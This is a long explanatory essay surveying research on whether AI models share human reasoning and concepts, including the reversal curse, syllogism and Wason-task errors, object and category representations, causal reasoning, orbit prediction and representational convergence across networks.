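Holliday and colleagues asked 29 models whether one sentence follows from others. They wrote twenty versions of each pattern of inference, and twenty more with nonsense words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled". The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 89.5 per cent on the patterns whose validity nobody disputes, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Almost every model made a basic mistake with "might", accepting arguments like "Your keys might be in the kitchen, and they might be in the car, so they might be in both at once".

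The most revealing result is that many models drew an invalid inference involving the word "must". Suppose you know only that Fido is either inside or in the garden. Then you can say that either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. You can also say that it's not the case that he must be in the garden, since he might be inside. But you obviously can't conclude that he is inside. The models presumably did so because the argument looks like the ordinary step from "p or q" and "not q" to "p".

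When the second premise was instead that Fido *might not* be in the garden, many of the same models rejected the argument. Yet they also agreed that "might not" implies "not must". Anyone who accepts that implication and the first argument has to accept the second argument too. The leading models were often still inconsistent when they answered all three questions in one conversation, and how often depended on the order of the questions. A rival logic would differ from ours in which arguments it counts as valid, but that wouldn't depend on the order in which they were presented.

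### Facts that models can't reverse

In all these tests, the prompt contains the premises. Models behave very differently when they have to recall a premise from training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the description came before the name in training, as it does here, the model could produce the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first in training, the model was no more likely to follow the description with the right name than with a random one.

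But when the prompt contained the sentence, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 could reverse it almost every time. So it could infer "B is A" from "A is B", but it couldn't recall a fact it had stored as "A is B" when prompted with B.

A telephone directory has the same limitation. You can look up Ann's number in seconds, but if you have only the number, you may have to read the whole book to find Ann. This doesn't mean that the directory's owner has an unusual view of identity.

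Berglund and colleagues suggest that models have trouble reversing facts because of how they learn. Training on "A is B" adjusts a model's weights to make B more likely after A, but not to make A more likely after B. People also have some trouble with reversal, for example when reciting the alphabet backwards, but the researchers knew of no human effect this stark. They also found signs of the problem in what GPT-4 knows about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time. This result is less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its training may have made it reluctant to identify private people.

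Different training reduces the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, and the models did far better at reversal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. But even models that learn to answer in both directions may store a fact and its reverse separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that the two still had very different internal representations in such models.

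Reasoning step by step helps a model use the evidence it has, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the model may still be unable to retrieve the fact it needs. The reversal curse is therefore a difference in how a system stores what it knows, not a disagreement about which conclusions follow from which premises.

### What the newer models still get wrong

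Belief bias has almost disappeared from the best models, at least on syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested fourteen models on 160 syllogisms. In one, things with engines need oil and cars need oil, so cars have engines. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 99.6 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the four best models fell by less than two percentage points when logic and plausibility conflicted.

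The small Llama 3.2 3B lost 47 points, but this probably exaggerates its belief bias. The study counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and by its figures a program that answered "invalid" every time would lose 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing that, since it accepted only 16 per cent of the valid arguments.

Language models still make mistakes on the Wason task. Abe and colleagues tested them on 80 rules about what somebody must or must not do, and 80 arbitrary rules. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got all the rules about conduct right but only 70 per cent of the arbitrary ones, and Qwen3-14B got 97.5 per cent and 52.5 per cent. People also do better on rules about conduct.

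Some of these mistakes may not be mistakes, though. One rule is that if a card does not show a musical note, the opposite side has no word for a feeling. The cards show a note, a percentage sign, "Sad" and "Fast". The answer key lists the percentage sign and "Sad" as the cards to turn over, but two OpenAI models also chose "Fast". The paper's sample prompt does not state that each card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other, so "Fast" could have "Sad" on its back. That would break the rule if it is read literally, because "Fast" is not a musical note. Quine's advice to doubt the translation before doubting the speaker's logic is useful here.

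A more persistent weakness is losing track of possibilities. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. You then learn that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king in the second case too. But *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 per cent of people conclude that Mary has one. On the paper's theory, people keep the possibility that best matches the new information and drop the other too early.

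Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems designed to produce such errors and gave them to 38 models. Models that users rated more highly were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were ones that the theory predicts for people (a modest correlation of 0.36). *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of hard Chinese logic puzzles, suggests that models still have this weakness. For every model tested, 50 to 64 per cent of errors came from missing a possibility or adding one that the rules exclude, and at most 26 per cent came from misreading the rules. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol missed possibilities at least twice as often as they added them.

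Models also tend to keep earlier conclusions when new evidence goes against them. *DERELAB* (2026) found this confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Letting a model think at length before answering suppressed the bias.

### Taking "if" literally

The clearest difference in kind concerns what people mean by a sentence. Suppose Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he doesn't mow it. People tend to conclude that he didn't get the money, because they take Mary to mean *only* if he mows the lawn. Strictly, she left open whether he could earn it by washing the car. But if someone tells you "There's pizza in the oven if you're hungry", you assume the pizza is there whether or not you're hungry.

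Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people on such sentences in four languages. People adjusted their reading to the sentence, while some models kept to the literal meaning and others applied one interpretation to every sentence. Being a reasoning model made no difference. Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, asked 120 people and four models what conditional sentences presuppose, and found that the models that reasoned better gave less human-like judgements.

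This is not a different logic. If Mary had said "only if", a model that takes words literally could draw the same conclusion as everyone else. And someone who answered "no" would probably agree that Paul might have earned the money another way.

### Mistakes and standards

In Willert's example, a chess player who takes back an illegal move is still playing chess. Similarly, a model's error in reasoning shows that its standard of inference differs from people's only if the model also rejects correction, both for that argument and for others of the same form.

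Few of the errors here look like that, and many disappear when a model reasons before answering. Mistral 7B's score on Holliday and colleagues' test, for example, rose from 49 to 70 per cent when the model worked through the steps first. Nobody had given it a new rule, so it must already have been able to detect that some of its quick answers were wrong.

In Poddar and colleagues' test, Qwen3-Next Thinking rejected 57 per cent of the valid syllogisms and accepted hardly any invalid ones. For about 18 per cent of the syllogisms, its verdict changed when nonsense words replaced the ordinary ones. A stricter logic than ours could explain the rejections but not the changed verdicts, because a standard of validity applies to the form of an argument, so changing the nouns should make no difference.

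A direct test would be to argue with the model. Training rewards models for answers that people like, so a model may give in to a bad objection as easily as to a good one. A fair test would therefore include false corrections, such as telling the model that its valid inference about Mary and Sue is a fallacy. A model that accepts only the good corrections shares our standard, while one that accepts them all has no firm standard on the point. A model would be a candidate for having a different standard only if it understood the good corrections and consistently rejected them.

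### Did models learn these errors from people?

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations of why models showed belief bias. Models may have learned it from text in which people reason badly, or models and people may have developed it separately because it is usually useful. Most of what people hear and models are trained on is believable, so a bias towards believable conclusions saves people effort and improves models' predictions.

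Richardson and colleagues' problems were new and often about imaginary things such as magical substances, so models can't simply have memorised their answers. They could still have picked up from people a general habit of dropping possibilities. But in *HyperLogic* most models made more errors as the number of possibilities grew, which we would expect of any reasoner with limited capacity, whoever it learned from.

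The best models learned from human text and have nearly lost belief bias, so training on such text doesn't make the bias permanent. These models may still have learned logic from people, who also wrote the textbooks and the answer keys. To test whether the bias comes from imitation, researchers could remove bad arguments from a model's training text and see whether it still prefers believable conclusions. The reversal curse is much less likely to come from imitation. People write facts in both orders and can usually reverse them easily, so this failure seems to come from how the models learn.

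## Do AI systems share human concepts of objects and causes?

Tests of inference can't show whether AI systems share our concepts, because a program could get every syllogism about bakers and chemists right without having the concept of a baker. This also applies to concepts so basic that we rarely put them into words. For example, babies seem to expect a ball to still exist after it rolls behind a sofa, even though nobody has told them that it does.

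### What babies and networks expect of objects

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argued that babies expect an object to hold together as it moves, to go on existing when it is out of sight, and not to pass through other objects. (This sense of "object" is narrower than Putnam's, which counts a nose and the Eiffel Tower together as one object.) To test this, psychologists show a baby two scenes that match except that one is impossible, and time how long the baby looks at each, as in the experiments with dots. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out on the other side or never reappears. Babies tend to look longer at the impossible scene, presumably because it surprises them.

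Spelke and others attribute these results to *core knowledge*, a set of innate or very early systems for thinking about objects, space, numbers and other agents. Researchers have found a similar grasp of objects in other primates, crows and chicks, so it doesn't require a human brain (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*).

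Garrido and colleagues gave the same kind of test to V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns from videos with parts blanked out. V-JEPA predicts an abstract description of the missing part rather than its pixels. It learns how to form these descriptions during training, and they tend to leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every leaf in a tree. To measure surprise, the researchers compared V-JEPA's prediction of what would come next with what did. They checked whether the impossible video in each pair produced the larger error, which would happen half the time by chance.

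V-JEPA passed this test for 98 per cent of the video pairs in one benchmark, but for only 66 and 62 per cent in two others. It was still the only system that clearly beat untrained networks on all three. A network that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than the untrained networks. The language models were asked which video in each pair was impossible.

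V-JEPA learned some of Spelke's principles better than others. Five smaller versions averaged 86 per cent on hidden objects in the first benchmark, where untrained networks scored 51. But on solidity, the principle that objects don't pass through each other, they did not significantly beat untrained networks in either benchmark that tested it. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second. If so, it may have too few images of each collision to judge it, and its failure is weak evidence about what it could learn.

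Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge does not have to be built in, because even a model trained on 128 hours of video did better than chance. This shows that a learner can get some expectations about objects from experience, though not that babies do. V-JEPA's designers also gave it some help by making it predict descriptions rather than pixels. An opinion piece, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), suggests that video may not be enough. Babies have more than visual data, since they can also grab and drop things.

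### Which parts belong together

To expect a ball to reappear, a system presumably has to treat the ball as one thing. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in networks that process still images. A *vision transformer* divides an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. The design doesn't specify which patches belong to the same object.

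Li and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict from the numbers for two patches whether they came from the same object. For the best network, Meta's DINOv2-Large, the probe was right 90.2 per cent of the time. That is clearly better than the 72.6 per cent it would have scored by always answering "different", since most pairs of patches come from different objects.

The result depended heavily on what the network was trained to do. DINOv2 learns to give similar descriptions to different views of the same image. The probe scored only 76.3 per cent on MAE, another vision transformer, which learns to fill in missing pixels. So in both experiments, networks trained to predict pixels learned little about objects.

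Li and colleagues also made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The early layers of DINOv2 grouped patches that looked alike, such as the red parts of the boat and the cars. The middle layers separated the individual vehicles, and the later layers grouped all the cars together. The network therefore seems to distinguish individual objects before it groups them by category.

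The grouping also affects what the network does. When the researchers shuffled the relevant part of the representation among the patches, DINOv2 got worse at its training task, and a program that used its output to outline individual objects got worse too.

A follow-up suggests that this falls short of a concept of a whole object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that two patches of the same object are less likely to be grouped the further apart they are, although the probability never drops to zero. As a result, the grouping is weaker for large objects, and it separates two objects of the same kind less reliably than two of different kinds. For example, the front and back of a long train may not be grouped as one object, and two sheep standing side by side may be hard to tell apart. People sometimes make the second mistake too, but they still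 see a long train as one object.

In both studies of binding, the probes learned from images in which people had marked the objects, so the probes could only show whether a network's groups match ours. If DINOv2 also divided images in a very different way, the probes would have missed it.

On this evidence, networks can acquire part of the human concept of an object without anyone building it in. They learn that objects persist and, within limits, that an object's parts belong together. There is much less evidence that they learn that objects are solid. The networks seem to have an incomplete version of our concept, and nothing so far suggests that they have a different one.

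### Cats with elephant skin

Earlier image networks gave more reason to suspect that AI concepts of objects differ from ours. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. People nearly always identified a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat, while standard networks usually classified it as an elephant. But the same kind of network relied much more on shape after training on images in which texture was no longer a useful clue, so its wiring did not force it to rely on texture.

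*Adversarial images* were stranger. Researchers found that they could make a network confidently misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. In a well-known example from 2014, a network labelled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. The obvious explanation was that the networks had a defect.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial images exploit real regularities. They altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They built a whole training set this way, which would look mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on this set did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. Only the imperceptible pattern could have taught it to recognise real cats, so that pattern must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

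The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied that a predictive pattern can still be an *artefact*, something that arises from how the data are processed and not from the things themselves. For example, an ambulance's siren seems to drop in pitch as it passes, although the siren hasn't changed. The drop misleads people who don't know this, but others can use it to estimate the ambulance's speed. Buckner argued that we need to know what kind of pattern a network has found before we can call its answer a mistake or a discovery.

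This is close to Goodman's problem about grue. A network that recognises cats by an invisible pattern and a person who recognises them by their shape may have labelled every picture so far the same way. Their labels will differ when someone changes the pattern and leaves the cat alone. The person is then right about whether there is a cat, because we use the word "cat" for the animal. But the network may also have detected a feature of the pictures that the person can't see.

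### Tomatoes, milk and wine

Psychologists study how people group things by showing them three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Whether people group two of the objects together can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. If the third object is a table, people may put the tomato and the milk together, because both are food. If it is wine, they may put the milk with the wine instead.

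Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave this task to two language models. ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision saw pictures. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible trios, so the researchers tested only a sample, collecting about 4.7 million choices from each model and comparing them with a similar number from people.

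They then looked for a small set of dimensions that could explain the choices. The method gives every object a score on each dimension. To calculate how similar two objects are, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and drink, and the scores are:

- tomato: food 3, drink 0
- milk: food 2, drink 3
- wine: food 1, drink 3
- table: food 0, drink 0

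The similarity of tomato and milk is 3 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 6, and that of milk and wine is 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 11, so the tomato is the odd one out in a trio with milk and wine. If the table replaces the wine, the tomato and the milk go together, because the table's similarity to everything is 0. The method starts without labels such as "food". It adjusts the scores until they predict the choices, and people then name each dimension by looking at which objects score highest on it.

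Du and colleagues used 66 dimensions for each model to match an earlier analysis of human choices, so the equal number is not evidence that the models resemble people. But people and both models did share dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. When the researchers used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 ordinary categories, they were right 87 per cent of the time with the human dimensions, 83 per cent with ChatGPT's and 78 per cent with Gemini's. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

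Some dimensions appeared only in the human data, including red, white, black, tubular and spherical. Others appeared only in the models' data, including vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats. Humans and models have the same concepts available but weight them differently. Du and colleagues note, for example, that people can recognise a vegetable, but in this task they mostly seem to treat it as food.

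By contrast, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that networks trained only on images rely mostly on visual properties, whereas people rely mostly on what things are and what they mean. So people pay more attention to colour and shape than language models do, but less attention to appearance than image networks do. We would expect this if each system's similarity judgements reflect what it learned from, since people learn from both sight and language. The paper also found that a network's dimension that looks human at first may be less consistent than its human counterpart.

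*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) supports this explanation. The researchers compared many image networks with human similarity judgements and found that a network's size and architecture made essentially no difference to how well it matched people. The training images and the training goal mattered much more. All of these systems were neural networks, so we can't infer from this result what a radically different architecture would do.

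### Smelling flowers

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested whether it matters that a language model has never smelled a rose. They compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and four language models. Some questions had no direct link to a particular sense, such as how exciting a word is. Others asked how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or through movements of the torso.

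Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on questions without a direct link to the senses or movement, they found no sign that the models did worse. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, came closer to people than the other models did on visual questions and even on touch.

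*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found a similar weakness in Llama 3 70B, which learned only from text. The model's representations helped predict human choices in the odd-one-out task, but not as well as the agreement between people would allow. They also diverged from human judgements on visual dimensions.

But text contains information about sensory experience. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that people born with little or no sight can represent colours much as sighted people do. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* describes earlier work in which researchers gave language models colour words and recovered the colours' positions in a standard colour space from the models' internal activity. A model can therefore learn that orange lies between red and yellow without having seen any of these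 colours.

Models may also give poor ratings partly because they have trouble expressing what they know. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that a little extra training on human ratings substantially improved models' answers about the senses and movement. The models may already have had much of the information and needed to learn how people use the rating scale, or the extra training may have supplied the missing information.

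Even real differences in the ratings don't give the model a different concept of a flower. The questions are about human bodies, and someone who has never skied might be just as bad at rating how much skiing uses the torso. They would lack some knowledge of skiing but could still recognise it, talk about it and learn more.

### Robins and penguins

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found that language models put many category boundaries roughly where people do. They tested more than forty models on classic psychological data covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They used a standard procedure to sort each model's representations into clusters, then compared these with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55.

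The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category, such as "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. BERT, a much smaller and older model that learned to fill in missing words, reached 0.38.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference in terms of *compression*. If you sort eight animals into two groups of four, knowing an animal's group narrows eight possibilities to four, which is one bit of information. Fewer groups need less information, but the things in each group are less alike. The researchers added the number of bits to the average spread within the groups, and counted a lower total as more efficient. The models' clusters always had lower totals than human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards efficient compression, while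 people keep a richer structure that helps them reason flexibly.

The comparison favoured the models, though, because the procedure that produced the clusters searches for groups with as little spread as possible, and spread is half of the score. People did not develop categories such as *furniture* to minimise spread. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's efficiency and its performance on a widely used test of knowledge, which makes it harder to say what purpose the efficiency serves.

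The typicality result may also depend on measuring distances between a model's internal representations rather than its answers. Du and colleagues found that, for one model that accepts images, its odd-one-out choices matched human similarity judgements much more closely than the distances between its representations did (a correlation of 0.70 against 0.42). For a text-only Llama model, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. So measuring distances can sometimes make a model look less human than it behaves.

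Models and people share most broad categories of things, but differ in which features they emphasise and in how they represent good and bad examples of a category. This is a smaller difference than having different concepts. As with arithmetic, the agreement may simply come from human training data.

### What it takes to understand a cause

A barometer's needle falls before a storm. Someone who knows only this *correlation* can use the needle to predict the weather. To understand causes, she also needs to know what an *intervention* would do. Pushing the needle down with her finger won't cause a storm, because low pressure causes both the falling needle and the storm.

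A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients who take a pill recover, and so do half of those who don't. Ann took the pill and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? She would have if the pill does nothing, but not if it cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and stops the others from recovering. Both possibilities fit the trial results, so even a perfect record of interventions may not answer a counterfactual question.

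Psychologists often study causal reasoning with a *collider*, in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. Suppose a car fails to start if and only if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and each problem has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one is 19 per cent, so if the car doesn't start, the chance that the battery is flat rises to 10/19, or about 53 per cent. If you then find that the tank is empty, the chance of a flat battery falls back to 10 per cent. This drop is called *explaining away*, because the empty tank is enough to explain why the car didn't start.

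*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) notes that people explain away less than they should and tend to treat independent causes as if they were connected. For example, finding an empty tank should not change your opinion of the battery before anyone has tried to start the car.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most language models don't share these habits, even though they learn from human text. They explained away strongly, judging one cause much less likely once they knew another was present, and mostly treated independent causes as independent. Irrelevant text or abstract wording changed many models' answers, but reasoning step by step often made the answers more stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and other newer, larger models were hardly affected.

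Here the models follow the rules of probability more closely than people do. That doesn't mean they reason better about real cars, because an owner who forgets to fill the tank may also neglect the battery, so the two problems may not be independent. According to the study, reasoning so strictly by the rules could fail in situations full of uncertainty.

### Causal parrots

In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". They argued that a model can output "smoking causes cancer" because people have written it many times, not because the model has inferred anything about causes. On this view, some of the correlations between words in the training text happen to state causal facts.

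One reply is that people also learn most of their causal knowledge from others. Few of us, for example, have tested whether smoking causes cancer. Text records a huge number of interventions, from clinical trials to failed recipes, so a model that learns from it has access to more than passive observations.

The collider experiments provide a better reply, at least for the newer models. A model that only parrots its training text should do well on familiar stories and badly when abstract wording replaces them, but the strongest models gave almost the same answers either way. They must have learned something general about how causes combine. Still, the experiments gave the models the causes, so they don't show that the models could have discovered those causes themselves.

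### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could discover a law from observations, with no text to imitate. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

Newton explained such orbits by a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had found this law, it should have been easy to teach it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it some examples of the correct forces, but it predicted the rest poorly. When they searched for a formula that described its predictions, they got nonsense, such as a force that depends on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. Different samples of solar systems produced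 different formulas. The same search recovered Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a simple program that was given the planets' masses, positions and velocities.

Three leading language models of 2025 also did badly on a smaller version of the task, although all of them could no doubt have stated Newton's law. They were given a planet's positions and ten values of the force, but the instructions didn't say that the values were forces. So the models may have had the concept but failed to recognise when to use it.

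Experiments with the board game Othello give a clue to what networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves, then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The networks had kept the information they needed to predict legal moves but confused boards that differed in other ways.

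A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise during training so that small errors would not build up and send the predicted path into the sun.

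What the network represented depended on how many past positions it could use. With a hundred, it represented the length and width of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits in the early seventeenth century, before Newton. It represented the force almost perfectly instead when it could use only two.

A planet's last two positions show how far and in what direction it moved. Without any force, it would repeat that movement, so to predict the next position, the network has to calculate how much the sun's pull bends the path. With a hundred positions, the network can fit an ellipse and follow the curve. Fitting an ellipse was also more accurate over long periods, because a small error in one position has little effect on an ellipse fitted to a hundred.

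This is the clearest case so far of a difference in architecture leading to a difference in concepts. Two networks of the same type, trained on the same orbits, learned to represent different quantities because one could use more of the past. But the evidence for the Newtonian network is limited. Liu and colleagues gave every sun in their data the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also only speculate that it would handle unfamiliar situations better than the other network, as a concept of cause should allow.

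Whether AI systems share human concepts of causes therefore depends on how they learned. Language models use human causal concepts, and the best apply them more consistently than people do in simple problems. A network that learns only to predict observations may never need the concept of a force. Kepler also described planetary orbits correctly without Newton's law, so the lack of that concept doesn't show that the network has an alien mind.

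## Do differently built systems arrive at the same concepts?

When two networks were trained on the same planetary orbits, one learned an ellipse and the other learned a force. Even so, many researchers expect AI systems to become more alike as they improve. If systems with different designs and data keep arriving at the same groupings, those groupings may come from the world rather than from the systems' wiring.

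### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks with different data, training goals and kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a network that learns from enough of either should come to represent that world.

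One reason to expect differently built systems to arrive at the same concepts is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer that will do. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training favours simple solutions, of which there are few. Minsky argued similarly that anyone who searches through simple procedures will keep finding the same ones.

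Huh and colleagues also prove that, under some common training methods, a network that receives only pictures and one that receives only sentences would end up with the same similarities between items. The proof assumes an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Suppose umbrellas turn up in 2 per cent of all scenes but in 20 per cent of scenes close in time to rain, ten times as often. Because pictures and sentences match one to one, the ratio is ten whichever you count. The training methods push each network's measure of how similar two items are towards the logarithm of this ratio, plus a constant.

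Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. No description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph.

### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether both represent the same things as similar. They can't compare them number by number, because one network may represent a picture with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the order of the numbers is arbitrary.

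Suppose one network has processed a thousand photographs and another has processed their captions. For a photograph of a beagle, the five most similar photographs show a spaniel, a labrador, a wolf, a fox and a sofa. For the beagle's caption, the five most similar captions describe a spaniel, a labrador, a wolf, a kennel and a cat. Three of the five match, so the score for the beagle is 0.6. The average score over all thousand pairs is the *mutual nearest-neighbour* score, which is 1 if every neighbour matches and 0 if none do.

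Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each item, they measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours, the items a network represents most similarly, were the same in both networks. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01 with their 1,024 items, so the overlap isn't an accident. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

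### Neighbours without distances

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Similarity measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, and not only their neighbours, tend to give higher scores to networks that use more numbers per item. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, so the best match will look good by chance alone.

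To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, found the best match again, and repeated this many times. They counted only how far the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. Before the correction, one standard measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, across 204 pairs of an image network and a language model. The correction reduced that correlation to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

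Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Similarly, the London Underground map shows which stations are next to each other but not how far apart they are.

But unlike the overall measures, the neighbour score ignores both distances and everything far away. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences with a measure that covers the whole collection but still ignores distances. It is like joining the same thousand towns on two different maps with the shortest possible set of roads, then calculating the share of roads the maps have in common. This score also tended to rise with the ability of the models, and across the same number of pairs it followed the neighbour score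 very closely (a correlation of 0.968).

You et al. then required the networks to agree about distances too. At one setting, a shared neighbour counted about 60 per cent less if the two networks' distances differed by 10 per cent. The neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original level and the road score to 35 per cent. At a setting ten times as strict, both fell to about 6 per cent. That setting heavily penalises even a 1 per cent difference, so the low scores don't mean that the distances are unrelated. The more important result is that the advantage of better models also shrank as the requirement became stricter.

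### Larger collections

With only 1,024 pictures, two networks may have the same nearest neighbour for a picture simply because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the agreement score between one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, an image network's nearest neighbour might now be another car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car, so the two differ even though both are sensible matches.

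Two image networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared with each other on the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image networks and language models share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently. Longer captions stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so details missing from the captions can't be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to animals with different senses, such as ticks, which sense differences in heat, and bats, which sense echoes. They also found that recent language models, when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, no longer followed the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported.

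### Why the measures disagree

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reached different conclusions largely because they used different tests. Suppose one network places a cat at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a dog, a horse and a car, and another places it at 1, 4 and 9. The cat's nearest neighbour and the order of the other items are the same in both networks, but the distances differ. If two networks have the same distances, they must also have the same order, and if they have the same order, they must have the same nearest neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse.

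Shi and colleagues arrange the tests in a *lattice*, a branching order from stronger to weaker. Agreement about all distances is at the top. The tests for neighbours and shortest roads are on separate branches lower down, so two networks can pass either one and fail the other. The *Lattice Representation Hypothesis* is that the set of tests two networks pass specifies what they share, and that their training determines which tests they pass reliably. On this account, Huh and colleagues claimed agreement at the top of the lattice but had evidence from near the bottom.

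The difference in collection size explains much of the dispute. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1 per cent, while ten out of 15 million are the closest 0.00007 per cent, so Koepke and colleagues' larger collection makes the test much harder. Some networks still pass harder tests of this kind. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the score between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly changed, while the typical score between image networks and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

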